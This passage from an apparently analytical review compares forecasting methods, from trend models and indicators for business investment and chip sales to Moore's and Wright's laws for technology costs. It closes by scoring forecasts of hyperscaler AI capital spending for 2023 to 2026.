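Economists later derived investment equations from first principles, by working out how a firm with rational expectations would spread its investment over time. In *New and Old Models of Business Investment*, Oliner, Rudebusch and Sichel (1995) tested two of these "Euler equations", one of which allowed for the time it takes to build things. They judged the models mainly by their out-of-sample forecasts, whereas earlier comparisons had looked at how well models fitted past data. They found that the traditional models forecast better than both Euler equations, despite the Euler equations' firmer basis in theory.

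### One quarter ahead and one year ahead

A trend model is harder to beat than an Euler equation. Kopcke compared the traditional models with an autoregression, a trend model that predicts investment from its own recent values. He estimated every model on data from the early 1960s to the late 1970s and forecast investment up to the early 1990s. The table gives each model's RMSE in billions of 1987 dollars, with quarterly spending at annual rates. The neoclassical model is an accelerator model that also accounts for the cost of capital.

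| Model | Equipment, one quarter ahead | Equipment, one year ahead | Structures, one quarter ahead | Structures, one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past investment only | 7.7 | 20.3 | 5.4 | 16.4 |
| Past investment and output | 6.9 | 16.1 | 5.4 | 17.4 |
| Accelerator | 16.6 | 19.3 | 31.5 | 27.8 |
| Neoclassical | 13.4 | 14.2 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| Tobin's q | 27.3 | 30.5 | 35.1 | 26.3 |
| Cash flow | 26.5 | 24.3 | 27.2 | 28.6 |

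Forecasts based only on past investment easily beat all four economic models one quarter ahead. One year ahead, they still beat all four for structures, but for equipment they did worse than the neoclassical model and slightly worse than the accelerator model. Adding output to past investment cut the one-year forecast error for equipment by about a fifth but slightly raised it for structures.

None of the four economic models included recent investment, so nothing corrected their forecasts once they drifted from actual investment. When Kopcke added the previous year's investment to the cash-flow model, its one-year RMSE fell to 15.4 for equipment and 15.2 for structures, both better than the autoregression, which used past investment alone. But a forecaster in 1979 could not have known to choose the cash-flow model, and the same addition left the q model less accurate than the autoregression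 for equipment and the accelerator less accurate for structures.

A model that fits past data well can still forecast badly. For structures, the annual version of the neoclassical model fitted the years 1962 to 1977 better than any other model in the table, with an RMSE of 1.9, but it had the largest error, 48.9, in the forecasts for 1978 to 1991.

### Nine indicators over two decades

Rapach and Wohar (2004) ran a larger contest in *Forecasting U.S. Business Fixed Investment Spending*. They compared an autoregression with versions that added one indicator at a time, predicting total investment growth over the next 1 to 16 quarters. They re-estimated the models each quarter on an expanding window of data starting in 1960. They tested forecasts for 1980 to 2000 as a whole and for each decade separately.

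Four of the indicators came from the traditional models: growth in GDP, Tobin's q, profits and share prices. The other five had earlier shown some ability to predict share returns. They were the dividend yield, the ratio of consumption to wealth, the gap between long and short interest rates (the term spread), the gap between the yields of riskier and safer corporate bonds (the default spread), and the short interest rate relative to its average over the past year. The table shows the RMSE with each indicator divided by the autoregression's RMSE.

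| Indicator | 1980s, 4 quarters | 1980s, 8 quarters | 1980s, 16 quarters | 1990s, 4 quarters | 1990s, 8 quarters | 1990s, 16 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Growth in Tobin's q | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Profit growth | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Share price growth | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
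| Dividend yield | 1.21 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Consumption–wealth ratio | 1.23 | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Term spread | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.64 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Default spread | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Relative short rate | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.38 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

GDP growth was the most dependable indicator, but only at short horizons. Over the full two decades it cut the RMSE by 20% at two quarters, 13% at four and 3% at eight, but did not reduce it at sixteen. Most of this decline would occur even if GDP growth improved only the forecast of the next two quarters and each later quarter added an independent error of the same typical size. Those later errors would make up a growing share of the total, so a 20% reduction at two quarters would shrink to 9% at four, 5% at eight and 2% at sixteen.

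The five financial indicators performed very differently in the 1980s and 1990s. At a two-year horizon, the dividend yield raised the forecast error by 35% in the 1980s but cut it by 22% in the 1990s, when it was the best of the nine indicators. Across all nine, the rank correlation between two-year performance in the two decades is about −0.3. With so few indicators, this is no evidence of a true reversal, but a forecaster who had chosen the best indicators of the 1980s would have gained nothing from that choice in the 1990s.

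Stock and Watson had found the same lack of persistence when they used asset prices to predict output and inflation, even though asset prices are forward-looking. A share price, for instance, should reflect the dividends investors expect.

The term spread in the 1980s is also a real example of an indicator that contains useful information but makes forecasts worse. In forecasts eight quarters ahead, it passed a test similar to Clark and West's at the 10% level but raised the RMSE by 30%.

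Several of these figures probably make the indicators look more accurate than they were. Rapach and Wohar used revised GDP data. They also calculated the consumption–wealth ratio with weights estimated from the whole sample, which included data from after the forecast dates. Even so, the ratio raised the two-year forecast error by almost half in the 1980s.

### Using several indicators at once

To select indicators, Rapach and Wohar started with all nine and repeatedly dropped the least significant one until every remaining indicator was statistically significant. They used only data from before each test period. For the 1990s, the resulting model cut the RMSE by 33% three years ahead and 43% four years ahead, the largest gains in their study. For the 1980s, the same procedure raised the RMSE by 23% and 26% at those horizons.

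The four-year result for the 1990s is based on 28 overlapping forecasts, but the decade contains fewer than three separate four-year periods, all within one long investment boom. A forecaster who tested the procedure in 1990 against the previous ten years of data would have rejected it, although it began to work soon afterward.

Wohar and Rapach (2007) moved the test period to 1995–2004 in a follow-up, *Forecasting the recent behavior of US business fixed investment spending*. A model based on share prices was usually the most accurate and, at longer horizons, contained most of the useful information in the other models' forecasts. When they repeated the test for 1975–1984 and 1985–1994, various other models did best. They warned that the share price model might not remain the most accurate.

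Share prices and investment are linked on average. Kothari, Lewellen and Warner (2016), in *The behavior of aggregate corporate investment*, found that between 1952 and 2010 investment grew rapidly after high profits and high returns on shares, while recent changes in interest rates made little difference. This is an average over six decades, and in some of them the link may have been too weak to improve a forecast.

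A diffusion index avoids the need to choose between indicators by compressing a large set of series into a few common factors and using those as predictors. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* tested this method on the growth of output and investment. It found that the method made forecasts more accurate at short horizons, but found no evidence that it extends the maximum horizon at which forecasts have any value.

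### Asking firms what they plan to spend

Firms know their own budgets, so their stated investment plans should be a strong indicator. The US government has surveyed these plans since 1947. *Investment Plans and Stock Returns* (Lamont 2000) found that, from 1948 to 1993, plans at the start of the year explained more than three quarters of the variation in that year's growth in real investment. Explaining three quarters of the variation halves the typical error compared with predicting average growth every year, which makes this one of the largest improvements in the literature. However, the result measures fit within the sample, and average growth is an easier benchmark to beat than an autoregression.

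Kopcke tested whether the survey improved forecasts that already used other data. Adding firms' plans to forecasts based on past investment raised the one-year RMSE slightly for equipment, from 20.3 to 20.9 over 1980 to 1991, and considerably for structures, from 16.4 to 20.8 over 1978 to 1991. But the plans improved the q and cash-flow models, which had no other information about recent spending. For structures, forecasts that included the survey also often predicted turning points better, partly because firms answered it just before the year began, while the other data were older.

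The firms predicted their own spending well. From 1980 to 1991, their plans were off by about 2.5% on average. The largest miss was in 1982, when they spent about 8% less than planned. But the survey did not cover every business, and its respondents' share of total business investment rose from 80% in 1981 to 96% in 1991. Their spending therefore grew about 1.8 percentage points a year faster than the total, so even a perfect forecast of their growth would have been too high for total business investment. Between 1960 and 1980, the share had stayed between 77% and 85%. Lamont's sample includes those steadier decades, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

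Lamont also found that actual spending tended to exceed plans in years when profits were high, and that the gap had almost no relation to share returns in the same year. A forecaster who has companies' spending plans might therefore learn more from their profits than from their share prices.

### Forecasting chip sales

The closest precedent for AI hardware comes from semiconductors. In *Forecasting the Global Electronics Cycle with Leading Indicators*, Chow and Choy (2006) predicted worldwide chip sales with indicators of expectations, orders, inventories and prices. According to a survey by Steinmeister and Pauly (2025), *Human vs. Machines*, their monthly data ran from February 1992 to January 2005 and included the Nasdaq index, new orders, the ratio of shipments to inventories, and producer prices.

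Chow and Choy put these series into a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that predicts every series from the recent values of all of them. Because a VAR forecasts orders as well as sales, it can forecast sales further ahead than the lead time of orders. It also needs a lot of data. With sales, four indicators and, say, six monthly lags, each equation has 31 coefficients to estimate from 156 months of data.

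The Bayesian version deals with this by shrinking many coefficients at once toward a prior belief, departing from it only as far as the data justify. A common prior is that each series follows a random walk. The forecast then stays close to a simple trend model unless the data show that the indicators improve it.

Chow and Choy's Bayesian VAR predicted chip sales more accurately than an autoregression or a two-variable model that combined the indicators into a single index. It also predicted the turning points of the information technology boom and bust around 2000. That is encouraging for predicting the end of a boom, but the evidence comes from only one boom and bust.

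Later work mostly agrees. Aubry and Renou-Maissant (2014), in *Semiconductor industry cycles*, tested a wide range of methods on chip sales from 1991 to 2010 and again found that Bayesian models forecast better than models using only past sales. The Bayesian models also beat ordinary VARs, so the prior's restraint seems to matter as well as the choice of indicators. Lee, Hsu and colleagues forecast the output of Taiwan's semiconductor and computer industries with a Bayesian VAR that used data on related industries. It outperformed an autoregression and the published forecasts of leading market research firms.

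Industry insiders have indicators that outsiders lack, such as their customers' orders and the state of contracts. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a data provider, polls such experts for its forecasts. Steinmeister and Pauly compared these forecasts with those of statistical and machine-learning models across 110 product categories, one quarter ahead. When the models used only sales up to the previous quarter, the experts did well against them, although combining the two sets of forecasts improved accuracy. But WSTS publishes sales for the first month of the quarter together with its forecasts, and the experts probably know their own companies' figures earlier. When the models also used that month's sales, they clearly beat the experts. Much of the insiders' apparent advantage may therefore have come from knowing slightly more recent sales.

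### From quarters to years

These contests most strongly support using indicators to forecast AI spending over the next few quarters. Investment plans and orders can plausibly improve a forecast for the coming year. For forecasts three or four years ahead, the evidence for indicators comes mainly from the American boom of the 1990s, and the same methods failed in the decade before.

Indicators also have more room to improve forecasts of AI spending than forecasts of the older targets. Total business investment fluctuates around a fairly steady growth rate, so a trend model gets the long run roughly right and makes most of its errors over the business cycle. For AI spending, the long-run rate is uncertain. If a forecaster assumes growth of 50% a year and it turns out to be 30%, the three-year forecast is 54% too high. An indicator that revealed such a slowdown in advance would be far more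 useful than one that cut the error in total investment forecasts by a few per cent. However, none of these contests tested indicators on a series growing that fast.

The old relationships may not apply to AI investment either. *The Performance of Traditional Macroeconomic Models of Businesses' Investment Spending* (Kopcke and Brauman, 2001) found that changes in the mix of capital goods and in their relative prices had undermined the models' performance. The bank Nomura (2026) argues that demand for AI chips is more persistent than demand was in earlier cycles, which followed upgrades of consumer electronics. If so, lead times estimated from those cycles could be wrong for data centres.

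The Census survey's coverage problem could also recur in forecasts of AI spending. The spending plans of a few large technology companies cover only part of the total. To predict the total from those plans, a forecaster also has to predict the companies' share of it, which can change as smaller cloud firms, governments and AI developers build their own data centres.

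## Technology costs: time trends against cumulative production

Unlike total business investment, some technology costs change by tens of per cent a year. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year for almost four decades. Researchers have yearly records for dozens of technologies, so they can compare how well a time trend and an indicator forecast costs up to 20 years ahead.

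### Moore's law and Wright's law

As a general forecasting model, Moore's law means that the cost of one unit of a technology, $C_t$, falls exponentially with time:

$$C_t = C_0 e^{\mu t}.$$

The drift $\mu$ is negative when costs fall. The model includes no cause of progress, only the date.

Theodore Wright proposed the rival law in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacturing. Under Wright's law, cost falls as a power of cumulative production $X_t$, the number of units made so far:

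$$C_t = B X_t^{-w}.$$

In an experience curve, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates that $w$ is 0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling cut the cost by 23%. The usual explanation is learning by doing, in which manufacturers find cheaper methods as they gain experience.

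If $y_t$ is the logarithm of cost and $x_t$ is the logarithm of cumulative production, Wright's law for yearly changes is $\Delta y_t = -w\,\Delta x_t + \eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ is a random shock. This is an indicator model with no drift, so growth in cumulative production replaces the time trend.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these two laws and four others. They collected costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They then backtested each law from successive past dates.

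| Law | Predicts cost from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a one-year lag | Earlier cumulative production | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, inconsistent errors |

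Nordhaus's law is the closest of the six to the usual indicator model because it adds an indicator to the time trend. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their main comparison, which used 37,745 forecast errors from the other five laws.

Each error is the absolute difference between the logarithms of the actual and forecast costs. The square root of this error grew roughly in a straight line with the forecast horizon. For all five laws, the line started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 for each additional year of horizon. In base-10 logarithms, a line starting at 0.17 implies that a ten-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.47 at the slowest of these rates and 1.59 at the fastest. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Wright's law was more accurate than Moore's at long horizons,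 but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

Even this narrow lead for Wright's law comes from conditional forecasts. The backtest used the cumulative production that each technology actually reached as an input to Wright's law, while forecasts from Moore's law required only the date.

### Why the two laws nearly tie

Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the laws can give the same forecast. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate $g$, so that $X_t = Ae^{gt}$. Substituting this into Wright's law gives

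$$C_t = B\left(Ae^{gt}\right)^{-w} = BA^{-w}e^{-wgt}.$$

Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power $-w$. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate $g$, cost falls exponentially over time, which is Moore's law with $\mu = -wg$. Nagy and colleagues estimated $w$ directly for each technology and found that it nearly matched the value implied by the growth rates of cost and production.

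For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimate that $g$ is 0.318, or growth of 37% a year. Multiplying by 0.38 gives 0.121, so costs fall by about 11% a year under either law. A module that costs 100 today would cost 30 in ten years.

Now suppose production growth halves. The forecast from Moore's law stays the same, because it depends only on time. Under Wright's law, costs fall at half the old rate if cumulative production immediately starts growing half as fast. If growth in annual production halves instead, the decline in costs slows more gradually, because annual output is still large compared with the total made so far. The table shows the forecast cost in each case, starting from 100.

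| Years ahead | Moore's law | Wright's law, annual production growth halves | Wright's law, cumulative production growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 89 | 94 |
| 3 | 70 | 74 | 83 |
| 5 | 55 | 63 | 74 |
| 10 | 30 | 44 | 55 |

One year after a slowdown in annual production, the two laws' predictions still differ by less than one point, so it would take several years to tell which law was better, even after a sharp change in the industry.

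Cumulative production also smooths out fluctuations in annual production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues show that its growth rate varies about $\sqrt{\tanh(g/2)}$ times as much as that of annual production, where $g$ is the average growth rate of production. If $g$ is 0.1 a year, the ratio is 22%, and cumulative production behaves much like a time trend.

Researchers need technologies whose production did not grow exponentially to separate the laws, and Nagy and colleagues had too few of them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker have the same problem with AI in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), because computing power and METR's time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.

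### How fast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond's error formula for the random walk allows for a drift estimated from a short record. If yearly shocks are independent with standard deviation $K$, then $\tau$ years of them have a variance of $K^2\tau$. An average of $m$ yearly changes has a variance of $K^2/m$, and the forecast multiplies that average by $\tau$. The expected squared error is therefore

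$$E[\mathcal{E}_\tau^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The two parts are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the drift causes most of the error. The next table gives the typical error for a technology with $K = 0.10$, in hundredths of a log unit.

| Horizon | Drift known exactly | Drift from 16 changes | Drift from 5 changes |
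|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 5 years | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| 10 years | 32 | 40 | 55 |
| 20 years | 45 | 67 | 100 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies. Correlated shocks could account for the difference, since an unusually good year for a technology tended to be followed by another. They chose the strength of this correlation to match the errors, but a single value fitted horizons from 1 to 20 years.

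Forecast errors fell as Farmer and Lafond raised $m$, the number of past years used to estimate the trend, from 4 to 16, as they should if rates of progress are fairly stable. Technologies that improved faster did so less steadily. A line fitted across the technologies gives a volatility $K$ of about 0.10 where costs fall at a rate of 0.1 a year, and about 0.40 where they fall at 0.5.

Farmer and Lafond's sample makes cost trends look more reliable than they are. They started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which ones to leave out. Even for the remaining 53, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress.

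### Forecasting costs from production

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues extended this method to Wright's law, so that they could compare the laws' ranges of likely costs as well as their central forecasts. They dropped two of the 53 technologies because of problems with the production data. For Wright's law, the expected squared error is

$$E[\mathcal{E}_\tau^2] = \sigma_\eta^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{s_p^2 + r_p^2}\right),$$

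where $\sigma_\eta$ is the standard deviation of the shocks. The average growth of cumulative production is $r_p$ in the past data and $r_f$ in the forecast period, and $s_p$ is the standard deviation of past growth. If production always grows at the same rate, the fraction equals 1 and the formula matches the one for Moore's law.

Uneven past growth reduces the error because it makes $w$ easier to estimate. For solar modules, the fraction is about 0.85 if future growth equals the past average. With five yearly changes and shocks of the same size in both models, this would cut the typical ten-year error by only 5%. The effect of a boom is also hard to forecast, because the formula's squared-error term from estimating $w$ quadruples if production grows twice as fast as before.

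In the backtest, forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was slightly better at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts at those horizons, and its forecasts again used the true future production. An earlier test by S. Alberth in 2008 found Wright's law far better. Alberth measured horizons in doublings of cumulative production, while Lafond, Bailey and colleagues measured them in years, which is what someone forecasting a date needs.

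Outside a backtest, a forecaster using Wright's law must also predict cumulative production. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) does this by fitting S-curves to the spread of technologies. Its 90% range for solar electricity in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year. If cumulative production of modules were uncertain by the same factor of 16, Wright's law with an exponent of 0.38 would give roughly a threefold range of costs, before counting any error in the law itself. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, most energy models have also underestimated how quickly renewable energy would spread.

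A forecaster also has to decide whose production to count. Experience with one design may help makers of another, and manufacturers in one country may learn from those elsewhere. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 analysis of equipment for making hydrogen, shows that reasonable choices about this lead to materially different cost forecasts, even when the assumed learning rate is the same.

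### What wartime production revealed about causes

A forecast for an ordinary year can rely on the correlation between cumulative production and cost. To predict what happens if a government doubles its orders, a forecaster needs to know whether production lowers costs. Lower costs could instead increase production, because cheaper products attract more buyers. Costs might also fall because of advances in other industries. Adding a time trend to allow for those advances rarely separates their effect from that of production, because time and cumulative production usually rise together.

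American data from the Second World War avoid these problems because weapons orders depended mainly on military needs rather than prices, and production rose steeply before levelling off and falling. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) compiles 152 monthly series on labour productivity, the overall change in unit cost for more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten categories of contract. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work needed per car kept falling.

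Across the data, experience and a separate time trend each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs. If the same split applied to solar modules, halving the growth rate of cumulative production would slow the fall in costs by a quarter. A starting cost of 100 would then fall to 40 after ten years, compared with 30 under Moore's law and 55 under Wright's law. This is only an illustration, since the effect of experience varied widely even among the wartime products.

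The study supports a causal effect of production but doesn't identify the mechanism. Workers may improve with practice, or higher sales may lead companies to spend more on research. New machinery can also raise productivity while experience accumulates. Peter Thompson used better data on shipyards' machinery and other capital, and found that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning by doing in the construction of Liberty cargo ships.

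### Improvement rates from patents

A new technology may have too short a record of costs or performance to fit either law, but patents provide another source of evidence. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, estimated improvement rates from how recent a technology's patents were and how often later patents cited them. MIT News reports that the estimates closely matched rates calculated from past performance across 28 technologies. Benson and Magee expected the estimates to hold for more than ten years.

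Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, looked for a predictor of how fast technologies improve, using data on 30 technologies. They used cross-validation, repeatedly fitting a model to part of the data and predicting the rest. The best predictor was the centrality of the patents that a technology's own patents cite, a measure of how well connected those cited patents are in the citation network. It explained 64% of the variation in improvement rates, which implies that a forecaster who used it would typically miss a technology's rate by 40% less than one who assumed the average rate for every technology.

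In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee applied the method to 1,757 technologies covering the whole US patent system. Most of these rates are extrapolated from the relation found in the much smaller set of technologies with measured performance. A forecaster could use them as starting estimates and adjust them with a short cost history. However, the 64% describes differences between technologies, so it is weak evidence that patents would help predict a change in one technology's rate.

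### Model and expert forecasts of energy costs

Experts can consider policies, factory plans and laboratory results that a cost series does not yet reflect. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether this made their forecasts more accurate. They compared experts' forecasts for six energy technologies with those of four models, some based on time and some on deployment. All the forecasts were for costs in 2019, at horizons of up to ten years.

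The models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC, a climate research centre with a co-author on the study. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were also much more likely to contain the actual cost, which suggests that the experts were overconfident. The comparison covers only six related technologies and one target year, so it can't establish that models are better in general.

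Both experts and models expected costs to fall more slowly than they did in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues think that government policies and market changes probably sped up progress across the energy sector, so forecasts based on past rates of improvement predicted too little progress, including those from models based on deployment. Wind specialists also underestimated how quickly costs would fall. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what an earlier panel had predicted in 2015.

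Experts may be more useful for judging the technology itself. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2026 paper, describes a method that Sievert and colleagues introduced in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising, then used the answers to choose a range of learning rates from older technologies with similar traits. When they checked the method against past costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs.

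## Capital spending by the largest technology companies, 2023 to 2026

Like the energy experts, analysts who forecast AI spending have tended to expect growth to slow when it sped up. Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud and data-centre businesses. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spend the most, and many analysts add Oracle as a fifth. All five report capital spending every quarter, so analysts can check a forecast for the coming year soon after that year ends.

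### Spending since 2015

The companies define capital spending differently. Epoch AI found that Alphabet and Oracle report only cash payments, while Microsoft also includes equipment on finance leases, which it pays for over several years. These leases made up $29 billion of Microsoft's $118 billion in capital spending in 2025, according to blogger Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* on Platformonomics. Totals for the same companies and year can therefore differ by 10% or more.

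The table compares three series, in billions of dollars. Fitzgerald and the chart site Voronoi both cover the four biggest spenders. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* does not list the companies it covers, but its totals for 2023 and 2025 almost match Fitzgerald's. Fitzgerald's 2023 figure comes from subtracting the 2024 figure from the two-year total of $406 billion in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025).

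| Year | Voronoi | Vanguard | Platformonomics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 24 | | |
| 2020 | 94 | 97 | |
| 2021 | | 131 | |
| 2022 | | 159 | |
| 2023 | | 154 | 155 |
| 2024 | 224 | 241 | 251 |
| 2025 | | 416 | 416 |
| 2026 | | 777 (partly estimated) | 720–740 (company guidance) |

Spending grew by about 32% a year from 2015 to 2020, then slowed, and fell slightly in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. Amazon's cloud division and Meta cut spending while they shifted towards AI, and Google took more than a year to speed up its building. Only Microsoft, through its partnership with OpenAI, increased its spending substantially, by 45%.

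### Scoring one-year forecasts

A forecaster could have continued the previous year's growth, used average growth since 2020, or taken the consensus, which is the average of analysts' published forecasts. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 was growth of roughly 20%. For 2026 it was 34%. The next table shows how far each forecast missed, with a minus sign where it was too low. It uses Vanguard's series up to 2025 and the midpoint of the four companies' guidance, $730 billion, for 2026.

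| Year | Actual growth | Last year's growth continued | Average growth since 2020 | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21% | +11% | +11% | no record |
| 2023 | −3% | +25% | +32% | no record |
| 2024 | 56% | −38% | −25% | −23% |
| 2025 | 73% | −9% | −27% | −30% |
| 2026 | 75% | −2% | −24% | −24% |

Extrapolating the previous year's growth rate worked very well in 2025 and 2026. However, its forecast for 2023 was too high by a quarter, and its forecast for 2024 missed most of the boom because it extended the small fall of 2023. Over the three years with a recorded consensus forecast, extrapolation had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.28 in logarithms, practically tied with the consensus at 0.30. Without 2024, the errors would be 0.07 for extrapolation and 0.32 for the consensus, so the comparison depends heavily on one turning point.

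The analyst consensus also resembles a trend model based on average growth over several years. When the three forecasts were made, growth since 2020 had averaged 17%, 26% and 34%, while analysts expected about 20%, 20% and 34%. Whatever their individual models included, their consensus each time was that growth would return toward its average.

Two-year forecasts that extended the latest growth rate were more erratic. Continuing 2022's growth gave a forecast for 2024 that was only 3% too low, because the dip in 2023 and the jump in 2024 cancelled out. Continuing 2023's fall gave a forecast for 2025 that was 65% too low. Continuing 2024's growth would have given a forecast for 2026 that was about 19% too low, which is still closer than analysts' estimates at the start of 2025. *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle* (Barton) reports that the consensus for 2026 rose 65% between the start of 2025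 and late that year, to about 518 billion dollars. The estimate at the start of 2025 must therefore have been about 314 billion, less than half of what the four companies now plan to spend.

### The forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, the consensus forecast was that hyperscalers' capital spending would grow by 34%, according to a note by the bank Wells Fargo quoted in *The $600 billion wave of AI 'capex' growth boosting stocks* (Edwards, 2026). Wells Fargo also reported that sales at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, suggested growth of 49%, and that hyperscalers' spending had grown by 70% over the previous twelve months. Growth had exceeded the consensus forecast of a year earlier by 50 percentage points, according to the bank.

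The companies gave their own guidance around the end of January. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total for the four biggest spenders at about 640 billion dollars, including an estimate for Microsoft, which does not publish calendar-year guidance. The table applies each growth rate to the 416 billion dollars these four companies spent in 2025.

| Forecast | Growth | Spending in 2026, billions | Gap to guidance of 730 billion |
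|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 34% | 558 | −24% |
| TSMC's sales | 49% | 620 | −15% |
| Companies' first guidance | 54% | 640 | −12% |
| Previous twelve months continued | 70% | 708 | −3% |

The year isn't over, but the ranking is unlikely to change. The four companies spent over 515 billion dollars in the first nine months, including more than 210 billion in the third quarter. Fourth-quarter spending would have to fall to 43 billion to match the consensus, or to about 105 billion, half the third-quarter amount, to match the TSMC forecast.

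The indicators were more accurate than the analysts but not more accurate than the trend, partly because of lead time. TSMC's January sales reflected chips that customers had already ordered, and each company's first guidance reflected projects it had already approved, so neither included what the companies would decide to add during the year. The trend model did not distinguish between approved and unapproved projects, which helped its accuracy in 2026.

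Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to five companies' quarterly capital spending from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, and found growth of 72% a year. Its *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* extends that trend to 2026, giving $770 billion, which was above company and analyst projections at the time. The five companies spent $330 billion in the first half of 2026, and as of August analysts expected another $469 billion in the second half. The total would be $799 billion, 4% above the trend.

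These comparisons need to use the same group of companies. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that spending will rise by 106% in 2026, to $957 billion. TrendForce includes four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) as well as the five American ones, so its higher figure doesn't by itself show that a 70% trend forecast is far too low.

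### How analysts revised their estimates

Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) presents a Barron's analysis of more than ten years of estimates. By August 2026, analysts had raised their estimates of fiscal 2027 capital spending by an average of 183% across the five companies, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade.

| Company | Rise in the estimate for fiscal 2027 |
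|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% |
| Oracle | 262% |
| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
| Microsoft | 78% |

A rise of 183% means that the first estimates were about 35% of the latest ones. The average weights Oracle and Amazon equally, although Amazon spends more than twice as much, but even the smallest of the companies' revisions is more than double the normal 33%. That normal revision means that analysts' first estimates were already about a quarter lower than their later ones in an ordinary year, which is the one-sided pattern the revision test is meant to detect. A forecaster could have corrected for it by scaling up new estimates, but a correction based on the normal 33% would have covered only a small part of the recent gap.

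These revisions don't yet show that the earlier forecasts were wrong, because fiscal 2027 has barely begun for some of the companies. Forecasts for 2026 can be checked sooner. According to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026), the research firm Dell'Oro expected in early 2025 that worldwide data-centre spending would reach $1 trillion a year by 2029. Spending reached $726 billion in 2025, and Dell'Oro now expects it to pass $1 trillion in 2026, three years earlier than it first forecast.

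*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) reviews such forecasts and finds that many defined the market too narrowly. For example, a 2023 forecast counted the large AI models that companies would probably train and the chips needed to train them, but left out most of the chips needed to run those models for customers. Forecasts of broader totals were more accurate. A January 2024 forecast overestimated worldwide chip sales that year by 2%, and sales in 2025 were 11% higher than it predicted. Growth in AI chips and memory made detailed forecasts badly wrong but had a modest effect on the total.

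### What each indicator measures

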